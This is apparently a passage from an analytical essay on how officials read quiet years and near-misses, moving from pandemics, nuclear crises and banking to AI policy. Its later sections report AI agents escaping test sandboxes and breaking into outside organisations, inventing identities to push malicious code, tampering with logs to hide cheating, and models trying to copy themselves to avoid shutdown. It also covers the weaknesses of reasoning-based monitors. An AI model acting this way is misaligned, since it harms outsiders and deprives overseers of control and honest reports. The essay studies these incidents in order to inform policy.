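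This was defensible as a statement about the average American's risk that week, but it was a poor guide to the following month, because infections that double every four days grow 128-fold in four weeks. By late March Sunstein was arguing, again for Bloomberg, that the numbers supported aggressive measures. We can't tell from one article what Sunstein was thinking, and he held no government post at the time. Still, the column shows how someone can correctly warn against overreacting to a frightening possibility and, in doing so, give too little weight to the possibility itself.

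### Nuclear crises

No nuclear crisis has ended in a nuclear war, so officials have only close calls to learn from. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American military records to show that there had been more close calls than most people supposed.

One close call happened on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Pilots believed a war had started. Once staff at the base learned of the mistake, an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

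Sagan argued that the military learned less from such events than it should have. Commanders had reasons to keep embarrassing incidents quiet, to blame an individual, or to treat the safe outcome as proof that the safeguards worked. When they did learn, they sometimes drew only a narrow lesson. In November 1979, a training exercise fed into the warning computers looked like a large Soviet attack. The air defence command moved such tests to a separate site, but seven months after the false alarm, a faulty computer chip at the same headquarters produced more false warnings.

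In both cases officers checked the warnings against other sensors and found no missiles. The close calls are partly evidence that the system worked as its designers intended and that its barriers are strong. An independent radar that shows an empty sky is a real safeguard, and its success should raise anyone's confidence in it. It is much less reassuring when the safeguard is an officer driving to the runway and getting there in time. Sagan's point holds best for lucky escapes like that one.

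Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars and officials have remembered luck in the Cuban missile crisis as good management, and so have become overconfident that leaders can control the next crisis. For example, Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked for President Kennedy, wrote in 1965 that the handling of the crisis was "so brilliantly controlled, so matchlessly calibrated". But Kennedy himself reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

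Later discoveries made the handling of the Cuban missile crisis look less controlled. American destroyers had dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, though accounts differ on how close its captain came to using it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned only in 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons during the crisis. He came to believe that luck had prevented a war.

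Other scholars think the crisis made leaders more careful. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The hotline is good evidence for this view because it fixed a fault the crisis had exposed. Messages between the two leaders had sometimes taken most of a day to arrive. The treaty is weaker evidence, since negotiations had begun in 1958 and many people wanted a test ban because they feared radioactive fallout. Meanwhile both countries went on building weapons.

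These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different people. The 1962 crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they took precautions within a year. Their successors learned of it as a story that had ended well. Pelopidas is persuasive about the story but offers less evidence that it led any later government to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. That would be hard to establish, because governments keep the relevant papers secret for decades and have faced few crises on that scale.

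### Disaster myopia in banking

Financial crises happen often enough that economists have developed a theory of how people forget them. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) tried to explain why banks lent so much to developing countries before the debt crisis that began in Mexico in 1982. Latin America's previous major wave of defaults had come in the early 1930s, and few of the bankers would have remembered it.

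In their account, bankers' estimates of the chance of a major shock can fall while the true chance stays the same, for two reasons. First, the availability heuristic lowers the estimate as memories of the last crisis fade. Second, once the estimate sinks below some threshold, bankers stop thinking about the event and in effect treat its probability as zero.

Suppose a banker puts the yearly chance of a general default in some country at 4%, and expects to lose half of her loans there if it happens. She needs to charge 2 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. If her 4% came from one default in the past 25 years, another 20 years without a default should lower it to one in 45, or about 2.2%, and the extra charge to 1.1 points. A banker with disaster myopia cuts the charge well below this reasonable level and eventually charges nothing for the risk.

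Competition makes the error worse. A bank that charges nothing for the risk can offer cheaper loans and take customers from a bank that charges the full 2 points. If the true chance of a default is 4% a year, the careless bank has a 44% chance of getting through 20 years without one. By then the careful bank may have lost its customers or replaced its manager.

The minister's sense of safety doesn't weaken the dam unless she cuts its maintenance. But bankers who feel safe lend more and keep less capital to absorb losses, so Guttentag and Herring expect the financial system to become more vulnerable the longer it goes without a shock. A long calm period should therefore worry a supervisor more than it would if the danger were constant.

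The theory also applies to supervisors, who could restrain the banks but live through the same calm years. American deposit insurance looks like an example. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, from a fund that banks pay into. A 1996 law stopped it from charging sound banks once the fund passed a set size, and for the next ten years the great majority of banks paid nothing. Bank failures were rare in most of those years. The crisis then began, and by late 2009 the fund was in deficit. Collecting premiums while banks could easily afford them would have made more sense. But the law does not show that the FDIC's own staff underrated the danger, because Congress set the limit and banks had an obvious interest in keeping the money.

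Herring never claimed that disaster myopia was the only cause of banking crises. Business Standard's *Banking Disasters* summarises a later article in which he also blames managers' bonuses, bankers' tendency to copy each other, inactive regulators and government safety nets. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes work by Herring and Susan Wachter that finds both disaster myopia and moral hazard in property lending. Moral hazard means taking a risk because somebody else will bear part of the loss, so a banker who expects a government rescue may lend recklessly even when he judges the danger accurately.

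One way to tell these apart is to see what bankers do with their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong, in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), examined the home purchases of managers who had turned American mortgages into securities before the 2008 crisis. Managers who privately expected a crash should have sold their houses or put off buying. On the whole, the managers in the study did neither, and some increased their exposure to housing more than comparable lawyers and stock analysts did. This is fairly good evidence that they believed in the boom. It doesn't prove that the time since the last crisis misled them, and it doesn't cover supervisors.

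### Whether officials gain anything from prevention

Elected officials may judge a danger accurately and still fail to act on it, because voters give them little credit for a disaster that does not happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending saved about 15 dollars of future damage.

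On those figures, a president could spend 100 million dollars to prevent 1.5 billion dollars of damage and gain no votes, or spend the same money on relief and gain some. He would have good reason to choose relief even if he had never experienced a quiet year and knew every forecast.

The 15-dollar figure is an average over past projects, and the next dollar may do less good if officials fund the best projects first. The study covers floods and storms, which happen somewhere in the United States every year. If voters ignore preparation for disasters they regularly see on the news, they probably ignore preparation for a reactor meltdown too, but the study did not test that.

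Other researchers doubt that voters are so indifferent. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which concluded that legislators were missing an opportunity to win support. Both findings can be true, because people who approve of preparedness when asked may still not base their votes on it. If legislators wrongly believe that prevention wins no votes, they will neglect it even though voters care about it.

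WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports a study in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino concluded that Americans opposed preparedness spending because they knew little about its advantages, not because they lacked experience with disasters. This finding fits poorly with the simple theory that quiet years make voters complacent. If that theory were right, people who had lived through a disaster should have been keener to prepare for the next one.

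Electoral incentives explain low spending on prevention better than they explain changes in it. Voters presumably reward prevention about as little one year after a disaster as twenty years after, so this alone doesn't explain why a government would relax as time passes. Officials' own sense of danger may fade, or the public's may, as when homeowners in flooded towns let their insurance lapse over several years. If the public's fades, a politician who follows public opinion would cut spending after a quiet decade even if she still judged the risk correctly.

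The explanation also applies less directly to people who never stand for election, such as the FAA's managers and most bank supervisors, though they may still feel the pressure indirectly. In April 2024 two airliners nearly collided on a runway at Reagan National. Senators from Virginia and Maryland cited the event in opposing a plan to add five daily round trips at the airport, but Congress approved the extra flights the following month. Everyone involved must have known about the close call. Legislators who wanted a direct flight home, or one for their constituents, had a reason to vote for the plan whatever they thought of the risk.

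British officials seem to have underestimated one pandemic risk and done too little about another that they recognised. They ranked influenza as a grave danger for a decade but left many of the lessons of their own exercises unused, which suggests that they lacked a reason to act more than they lacked an accurate estimate. Their estimate for a new coronavirus was far too low. A better forecast might have improved the coronavirus plan, but it would probably have done little for the influenza plan, because officials already believed their influenza forecast.

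## Whether years without an AI disaster have lowered officials' concern

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries signed a declaration about the dangers of the most advanced AI systems at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. By June 2026 no AI catastrophe had occurred, and many governments had begun to talk about growth rather than extinction.

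Four claims must hold for the quiet years to explain that change: that no catastrophe followed the warnings, that officials took this as evidence against them, that officials' concern then fell, and that they changed policy as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because neglect of pandemics and of crowded airspace had several causes.

No catastrophe on the scale of a severe pandemic has followed the 2023 statement, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes in full. But the statement gave no date or probability, so signing it did not mean predicting a disaster within three years. An official who counts it as a failed prediction makes the same mistake as a minister who calls a 5% flood warning wrong because the week stayed dry.

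### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks, the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, came closest to saying the warnings had been refuted. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which rather disappointed the public, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The full post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, makes a more specific argument.

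According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He listed observations that did not fit this prediction. The leading models scored similarly on standard tests. Companies kept overtaking each other with new versions, which he thought should be impossible once a take-off had begun. Models were also specializing, and people still had to set their goals and check their work.

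Sacks compared a theory's prediction with what had happened, which is a legitimate way to argue. He did not claim that AI must be safe because it had not yet killed anyone. The closest he came was saying that the world had "so far" avoided a monopoly over AI, but his concern there was companies and governments gaining too much power.

The earlier the theory's supporters expected the take-off to start, the more his observations count against it. Suppose a reader gave the theory a 50% chance of being right and thought closely matched models were certain if it was wrong. If supporters had put the chance of a visible take-off by August 2025 at 90%, seeing closely matched models instead should cut the reader's confidence to about 9%. If they had put it at only 20%, the reader's confidence should fall to about 44%.

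At least one prominent forecast, *AI 2027*, had the take-off starting after Sacks's post. According to Brookings, it predicted that AI agents would become great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025 and would then improve themselves faster and faster. Close competition in August 2025 is therefore good evidence that no company had begun to pull away by then, but much weaker evidence that none ever would.

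His argument also covers only one route to disaster. A terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen without having a model far more capable than all the others. Sacks welcomed the spread of open-source models, which he said offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. Their spread makes a monopoly less likely, but it also gives more people who might misuse AI access to models nearly as good as the best available.

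Sacks did add that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", which fits poorly with the past tense of "were wrong". The argument also lost some detail when others repeated it. In the Fortune article *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, Lichtenberg (2025) summarized Sacks as saying that the ultimate doomer prediction of an uncontrollable superintelligence "hasn't come to pass". A reader who saw only that summary could easily think he was arguing from the absence of a disaster.

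### What other officials inferred

Around the same time, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, made the stronger claim that the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work) had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Like Sacks, he was reasoning from the pace of progress. According to the blogger Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, the only reason Krishnan had given by early September was GPT-5.

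Zvi compared such claims to arguing in 1911 that the risk of war between the great powers was fading because no war had followed a 1906 warning that the risk was growing. He also imagined someone in February 2020 dismissing a warning about Covid because nobody they knew had caught it. These examples show that a quiet period can follow a correct warning, but Zvi chose them knowing how they ended. A fair comparison would also count the many warnings that no disaster followed.

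Zvi was more even-handed about forecasts with dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Zvi estimated that the true figure in September was about 40%, and accepted that people should trust Anthropic's projections less as a result. Officials can reasonably trust a forecaster less after a missed deadline, but they have less reason to distrust a different forecaster, who gave no deadline, because of that miss.

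Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, organized the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Its agenda, unlike the Bletchley summit's, did not mention AI systems escaping human control, and she explained that there was "no evidence of that risk today". This sounds like an inference from the lack of AI disasters so far. But she also said she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed, so she may have meant that scientists disagreed about the risk.

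Her remark also depends on what counts as evidence. Two months before the summit, researchers reported that some leading models, in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown, tried to copy themselves to another server. Nobody was in danger, and a model's behavior in an invented scenario may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. A safety engineer would probably still have called the attempted copying a possible precursor to an accident and asked how much further it could have gone.

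Other politicians remained concerned about AI despite the years without a disaster. According to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026), Senator Sanders complained that Congress had done nothing since experts signed a letter of warning in 2023. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda told a witness that his testimony made superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also quotes Representative Dusty Johnson, who said people might have "become numb to the headlines" about AI's dangers but suspected that the hearing had frightened many of his colleagues.

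Johnson's remark resembles the idea that people take warnings less seriously when the predicted harm doesn't occur. But it is one legislator's impression, and he offered it while reporting alarm.

### Whether concern fell

Asking the same officials every year would be the best way to find out whether they became less worried. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, and found a mixture of concern, optimism and uncertainty. But the survey was designed to capture changes in the six months after the release of ChatGPT, so it stops at about the time of the extinction statement. In Britain, YouGov surveyed members of Parliament for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) and found that 44% felt optimistic about AI, while only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and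 society. These results cannot show a trend without a later survey to compare them with.

The remaining evidence is what politicians have said and signed. In July 2025 Brookings described policymakers as inclined to dismiss fears of extinction as "overblown and speculative". In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians, including a former minister for AI, have supported ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which refers to the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. MPs also debated AI safety in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025).

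The signatures do not establish that British concern had risen, because their number partly depends on how many politicians the campaign group ControlAI had time to visit. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's policy adviser García Martínez reports briefing more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Some supporters may have been worried for years before anyone asked them to sign.

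The clearest change in officials' concern was an increase in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the leaders of large financial firms. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would require new models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release. Members of Congress were also uneasy. A House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI that April, and an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min describes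 angst and fears of "destruction".

By then, almost three years had passed without a catastrophe, yet a company's announcement alarmed officials within weeks. The quiet years had not reassured them much, if at all. They were responding to new information about what a model could do, rather than to an accident, and it was reasonable for that information to worry them more.

But they were mostly worried about cyber-attacks, which governments and banks already knew could do great damage. American airlines likewise learned more from near-misses of a kind that had caused accidents before. A demonstration related to losing control of AI, which has no history of causing disasters, might have concerned officials less. Some of the work was also already under way. One of two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a framework for testing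 the government's AI systems was being prepared before Mythos.

### The Paris summit

Policy did change between 2023 and 2025, as the Paris summit of February 2025 showed. The AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley had become the AI Action Summit by then. In Paris, Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a 200 billion euro fund. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards. Researchers presented work on new security threats in hotels around the city because the official programme had no place for it.

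US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to Stanford HAI.

France's summit came fifteen months after Bletchley, but the shift away from safety began earlier, which weakens the quiet-years explanation. South Korea, which hosted a summit in May 2024, had already dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusion as main themes. In July, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had given the dangers of advanced AI a lower priority for its own summit. Only eight months had passed since Bletchley, which is very little time for officials to be reassured by the absence of a disaster.

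France also had reasons to play down AI risks that were unrelated to the years without a disaster. Pouget writes that the government wanted European technology to depend less on the United States, and that a French company, Mistral, was building competitive models. A government-appointed commission largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype and suggested that talk of them helped justify barriers that would protect the dominant firms, most of them American. France had also nearly caused the European Union's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules for powerful systems. It signed the Bletchley declaration while playing down the risks the declaration described, so its concern may already have been low.

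In the United States, the change followed an election. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. The order had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations and to report on models with possible military uses. New officials with different views replaced the policy in a day, whereas officials reassured by quiet years would presumably have relaxed the rules gradually.

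Competition with China gave officials on both sides of the Atlantic another motive, one they could have whatever they thought the chance of catastrophe was. Just before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that it cast a shadow over the summit. European leaders made it clear there that competition was now their main concern, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Krishnan later defined the AI race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Sacks called the doomer outlook a "self-inflicted injury" and feared that a mass of state laws could make the country lose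 the race.

The order of events also makes it unlikely that Sacks's reading of GPT-5 changed American policy. The Financial Times cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had switched its focus to making American chips and models dominant. Zvi pointed out in *GPT-5* that the administration had already been pursuing that goal for months. Sacks may have privately discounted the risk from AGI before GPT-5 appeared, but his post looks more like a defence of the policy than a cause of it.

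In the months after Mythos, policy followed concern only loosely. The White House planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but withdrew it at the last minute amid doubts among the president's advisers and opposition from technology executives. Under a leaked draft, the government would have asked companies for access to powerful models 90 days before release. Under the 2 June version, it asked for access up to 30 days before release, and companies could refuse, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. CSIS doubts that the order will change much in practice, because most of the leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models.

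In this case officials had become more concerned, but lobbying still weakened the result. The government sometimes went further in individual cases. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* relays a Financial Times report that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and paused the launch of an OpenAI model. But on 3 July Krishnan ruled out formal licensing.

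### A weaker role for the quiet years

The years without a disaster could have affected what officials did without persuading anyone that the risk was low. If an AI-assisted attack had killed several thousand people in the summer of 2024, Macron would have found it hard to host a summit about investment in February 2025, and Vance would hardly have dismissed concern about safety as hand-wringing. Even if French ambitions, the American election and competition with China had all been the same, officials would have had to deal with the attack first.

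The absence of a disaster may have left politicians free to pursue what they wanted for other reasons. This seems more plausible than the claim that they studied the record and lowered their estimates of the risk. It is also harder to test, because it predicts only that governments would have behaved differently after a disaster, not that officials would say or believe anything in particular.

None of these surveys, speeches and policies isolates the effect on officials of years without a disaster. Researchers studying pandemics can compare countries that had suffered from SARS with countries that had not, but every country has the same record on AI catastrophe. Researchers could still ask the same officials each year how likely they think an AI disaster is and why, and see whether those who stay in office become less concerned. They could also run experiments, for instance by giving officials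 the same forecast and reminding only half of them how long ago the first warnings came.

### What three years should have taught

A forecaster in 2023 might have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% over the next 30 years, spread evenly. After three years without a catastrophe, someone who had considered that forecast and a forecast of zero risk equally likely to be right should have lowered their confidence in the first forecast only from 50% to 49.9%. If the first forecast had instead given a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2026, their confidence in it should have fallen from 50% to 33%.

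Even that small change assumes that the danger was the same each year. Few of the people who issued the warnings thought so, since they were mainly worried about systems more capable than those of 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, in a passage quoted by the House of Lords Library, that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. It was unclear how fast these capabilities would develop or whether models would use them. The record from 2023 to 2025 is therefore weak evidence about models that have them.

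Officials could still have learned from the three years in which a great many people used chatbots, some with bad intentions, and no catastrophe resulted. This is fair evidence that widely releasing models as capable as those of 2023 and 2024 does not cause a catastrophe, and it should count against anyone who said that it would.

Slow progress was a better argument for waiting, but officials had to keep checking that progress was still slow. In July 2025 Brookings argued that AI companies were "not very close" to a system that could threaten people, and that the shift of emphasis at Paris was therefore "all to the good" for the time being. Nine months later Anthropic was withholding a model, Mythos, because of the harm it could do to other people's computers. Mythos was not the general intelligence that Brookings had in mind, but officials who had put off preparing for dangerous capabilities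 had less time than they expected.

### AI as a normal technology

The most serious argument for calm rests on the expected pace of AI adoption, not on the years without a disaster. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building useful products and adopting those products. They argue that adoption is the slowest stage because organizations have to rearrange their work, and that law and caution slow it further where mistakes are dangerous.

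Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must prove itself in unimportant work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They think one that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would fail long before it was able to cause one, so institutions would have time to see problems and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to build resilience, for example by strengthening defences and collecting incident reports, and they distrust policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies.

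Narayanan and Kapoor would expect three years without an AI disaster, but people who fear only much stronger systems would too, so the record does little to show who is right. Evidence about adoption is more useful. In the research that PYMNTS describes, most companies let AI agents look up information but not act on it. That was true of every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction companies, and no company surveyed fully permitted AI to act on its own. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, cautious institutions should behave this way.

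Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker where harm does not depend on ordinary firms adopting AI. A criminal with a model that finds software flaws does not have to wait for businesses to trust it, and an AI company can give its own systems a great deal of freedom before any customer does. Mythos could be cited for or against their argument. Its capabilities arrived faster than most officials had planned for, but Anthropic gave defenders access first, which is roughly the kind of adaptation they recommend.

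Much then depends on whether people learn from small failures before a large one, as airlines partly did and NASA, with its O-rings, did not. Officials who accept the case that AI is a normal technology therefore have a particular reason to take minor AI incidents seriously, since that is how they would find out in time if they were wrong.

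## How officials have read AI incidents that stopped short of disaster

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that some of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into another company's computers. Over the next few months Anthropic and the British and Australian governments disclosed similar events. As far as anyone knows, the agents injured nobody, and most of the damage was small. Officials now had these incidents as evidence, as well as the uneventful years, and had to decide how much the incidents should worry them.

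### Four incidents

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking cybersecurity tests that should have kept them off the internet. They got out, gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There they obtained some private data and credentials for many of the company's production systems.

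Anyone with those credentials could probably have damaged or altered software that many other companies rely on, but the agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's security staff did not notice the breach until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it, so OpenAI's own safeguards did little to limit it. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Their training may partly explain that restraint, but nobody had planned to rely on it.

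After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, the earliest in April, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of an organization's data. In another, a model put malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it.

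The site's security system limited the damage by removing that software after about an hour. A third model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. But the model that reached the database continued after recognizing that the company was real, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. The damage there depended largely on which companies the models happened to find, and the same conduct could have done much more harm at a hospital.

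Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took unrequested actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

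A safeguard worked here too, because maintainers routinely check strangers' code. This event might therefore not qualify as a near-miss under the narrow definition, which requires luck. However, a tired maintainer might have approved the code, and AISI judged that in several cases the margin was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

In the fourth incident, in June, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data for an ordinary research task got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and into other government sites. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent opened private files containing general Medicare data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign that it had obtained anyone's personal data, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення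 про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays the Guardian's reporting.

The intrusion was mostly harmless because of what those files contained. That was luck unless officials had deliberately kept patients' records elsewhere as a safeguard.

None of the four incidents came close to a rare catastrophe. The worst outcomes within a step or two were expensive breaches of the kind human criminals already cause. It seems fairest to call the incidents near-misses for a serious cyber-attack and precursors to anything larger. An agent that escapes its limits and acts against outsiders has taken some of the steps toward a disaster, but it would also need the ability and a reason to do enormous harm, and people would have to fail to stop it.

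### Signs of a growing weakness

Many researchers and some officials see these events as vulnerable near-misses, or disasters that almost happened. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, used the same phrase at a Senate hearing on 30 September. "Next time, we may not be so lucky," he said (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

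Their main argument is that several of the limits on the damage will weaken as AI models improve. A maintainer spotted one agent's false identities, but a later agent may write more convincing messages. The Claude models got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and more capable models could break into better-defended computer systems. AI companies keep releasing stronger models, whereas a dam's gates do not normally face a larger storm every few months.

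Deception made the agents' conduct worse than trespass alone. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the senators that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. AISI says nobody told its agent to deceive anyone and that the deception emerged as the agent pursued its task. It adds that such deception had been largely theoretical until recently.

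The companies were also slow to see what was happening. According to OpenAI's account, in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, security staff opened an investigation, blocked one known route and resumed the tests. The leaders handling that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

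This looks more like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy than managers growing used to a danger, because the people who restarted the tests had not received the most worrying information. IANS, a security advisory firm, also points to missed warnings and gaps in monitoring in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Independent reviewers could say little about those earlier weeks because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

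Nobody knows how many other incidents there have been. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of a security company, counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The co-founder's own tally is more than 80, though someone who sells security services has an interest in a high number. The delays are harder to dispute. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

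### Faults that engineers can fix

Anthropic takes a calmer view of its own three cases, which it considers closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and limits. By Anthropic's account, it told the models to break into a simulated network and said they were offline, but somebody had left a real connection open. A person given the same instructions might have made the same mistake, at least at first.

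The other incidents had identifiable causes too. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, so the task appeared impossible to the agent within the rules. OpenAI's test systems lacked the protections its customers get. OpenAI estimates that agents are over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and that its monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face.

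The agents also showed little sign of trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The only Anthropic model that stopped by itself was also the newest, which would be good news if later models did the same.

These are serious arguments, but some are weaker than they look. OpenAI tested the version of its monitoring system that it had in August, after a month of studying this incident, so the test does not show how well the system would catch something unfamiliar. The system also works by reading a model's written reasoning. Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in ways that people could not fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable solution.

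Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from its newest model's behaviour, because it saw only three incidents and had not designed them as a comparison. Its account also fits one of the incidents poorly. Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, wrote early on that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars gave the year as 2026. Anthropic concedes that this conduct fell short whatever the model believed.

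The Medicare case is also awkward for anyone who blames unusual tests, because nobody had asked that agent to attack anything.

The published rates do not settle the question. Anthropic's six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's ten to about 1 in 12. For Mythos 5 alone, AISI's rate is 9 in 43, or about 1 in 5. In most of Anthropic's runs, the model probably had no working route to the internet, whereas every AISI run allowed internet access. Some of AISI's agents also found and reused what earlier agents had left behind, so the ten runs were not independent.

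After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler took a middle position. It wrote that the disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". That still seems about right for the danger of catastrophe, although later disclosures have made a pattern of smaller incidents hard to deny.

The two sides mostly agree about what went wrong but disagree about whether companies will repair their defences as fast as the models improve. In the minister's terms, the incidents should raise anyone's estimate of how often storms come, because agents act against outsiders more often than most officials had assumed. They are weaker evidence of whether the last barriers would hold in a larger storm. Even if every one of TechRadar's 30 cases could have ended in catastrophe, 30 harmless endings would be compatible with a chance of catastrophe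 of up to about 10% in each case. The true figure is probably far lower, because these agents were so far from doing enormous harm, but that reason will apply less to stronger agents.

### Alarm and disagreement in Washington

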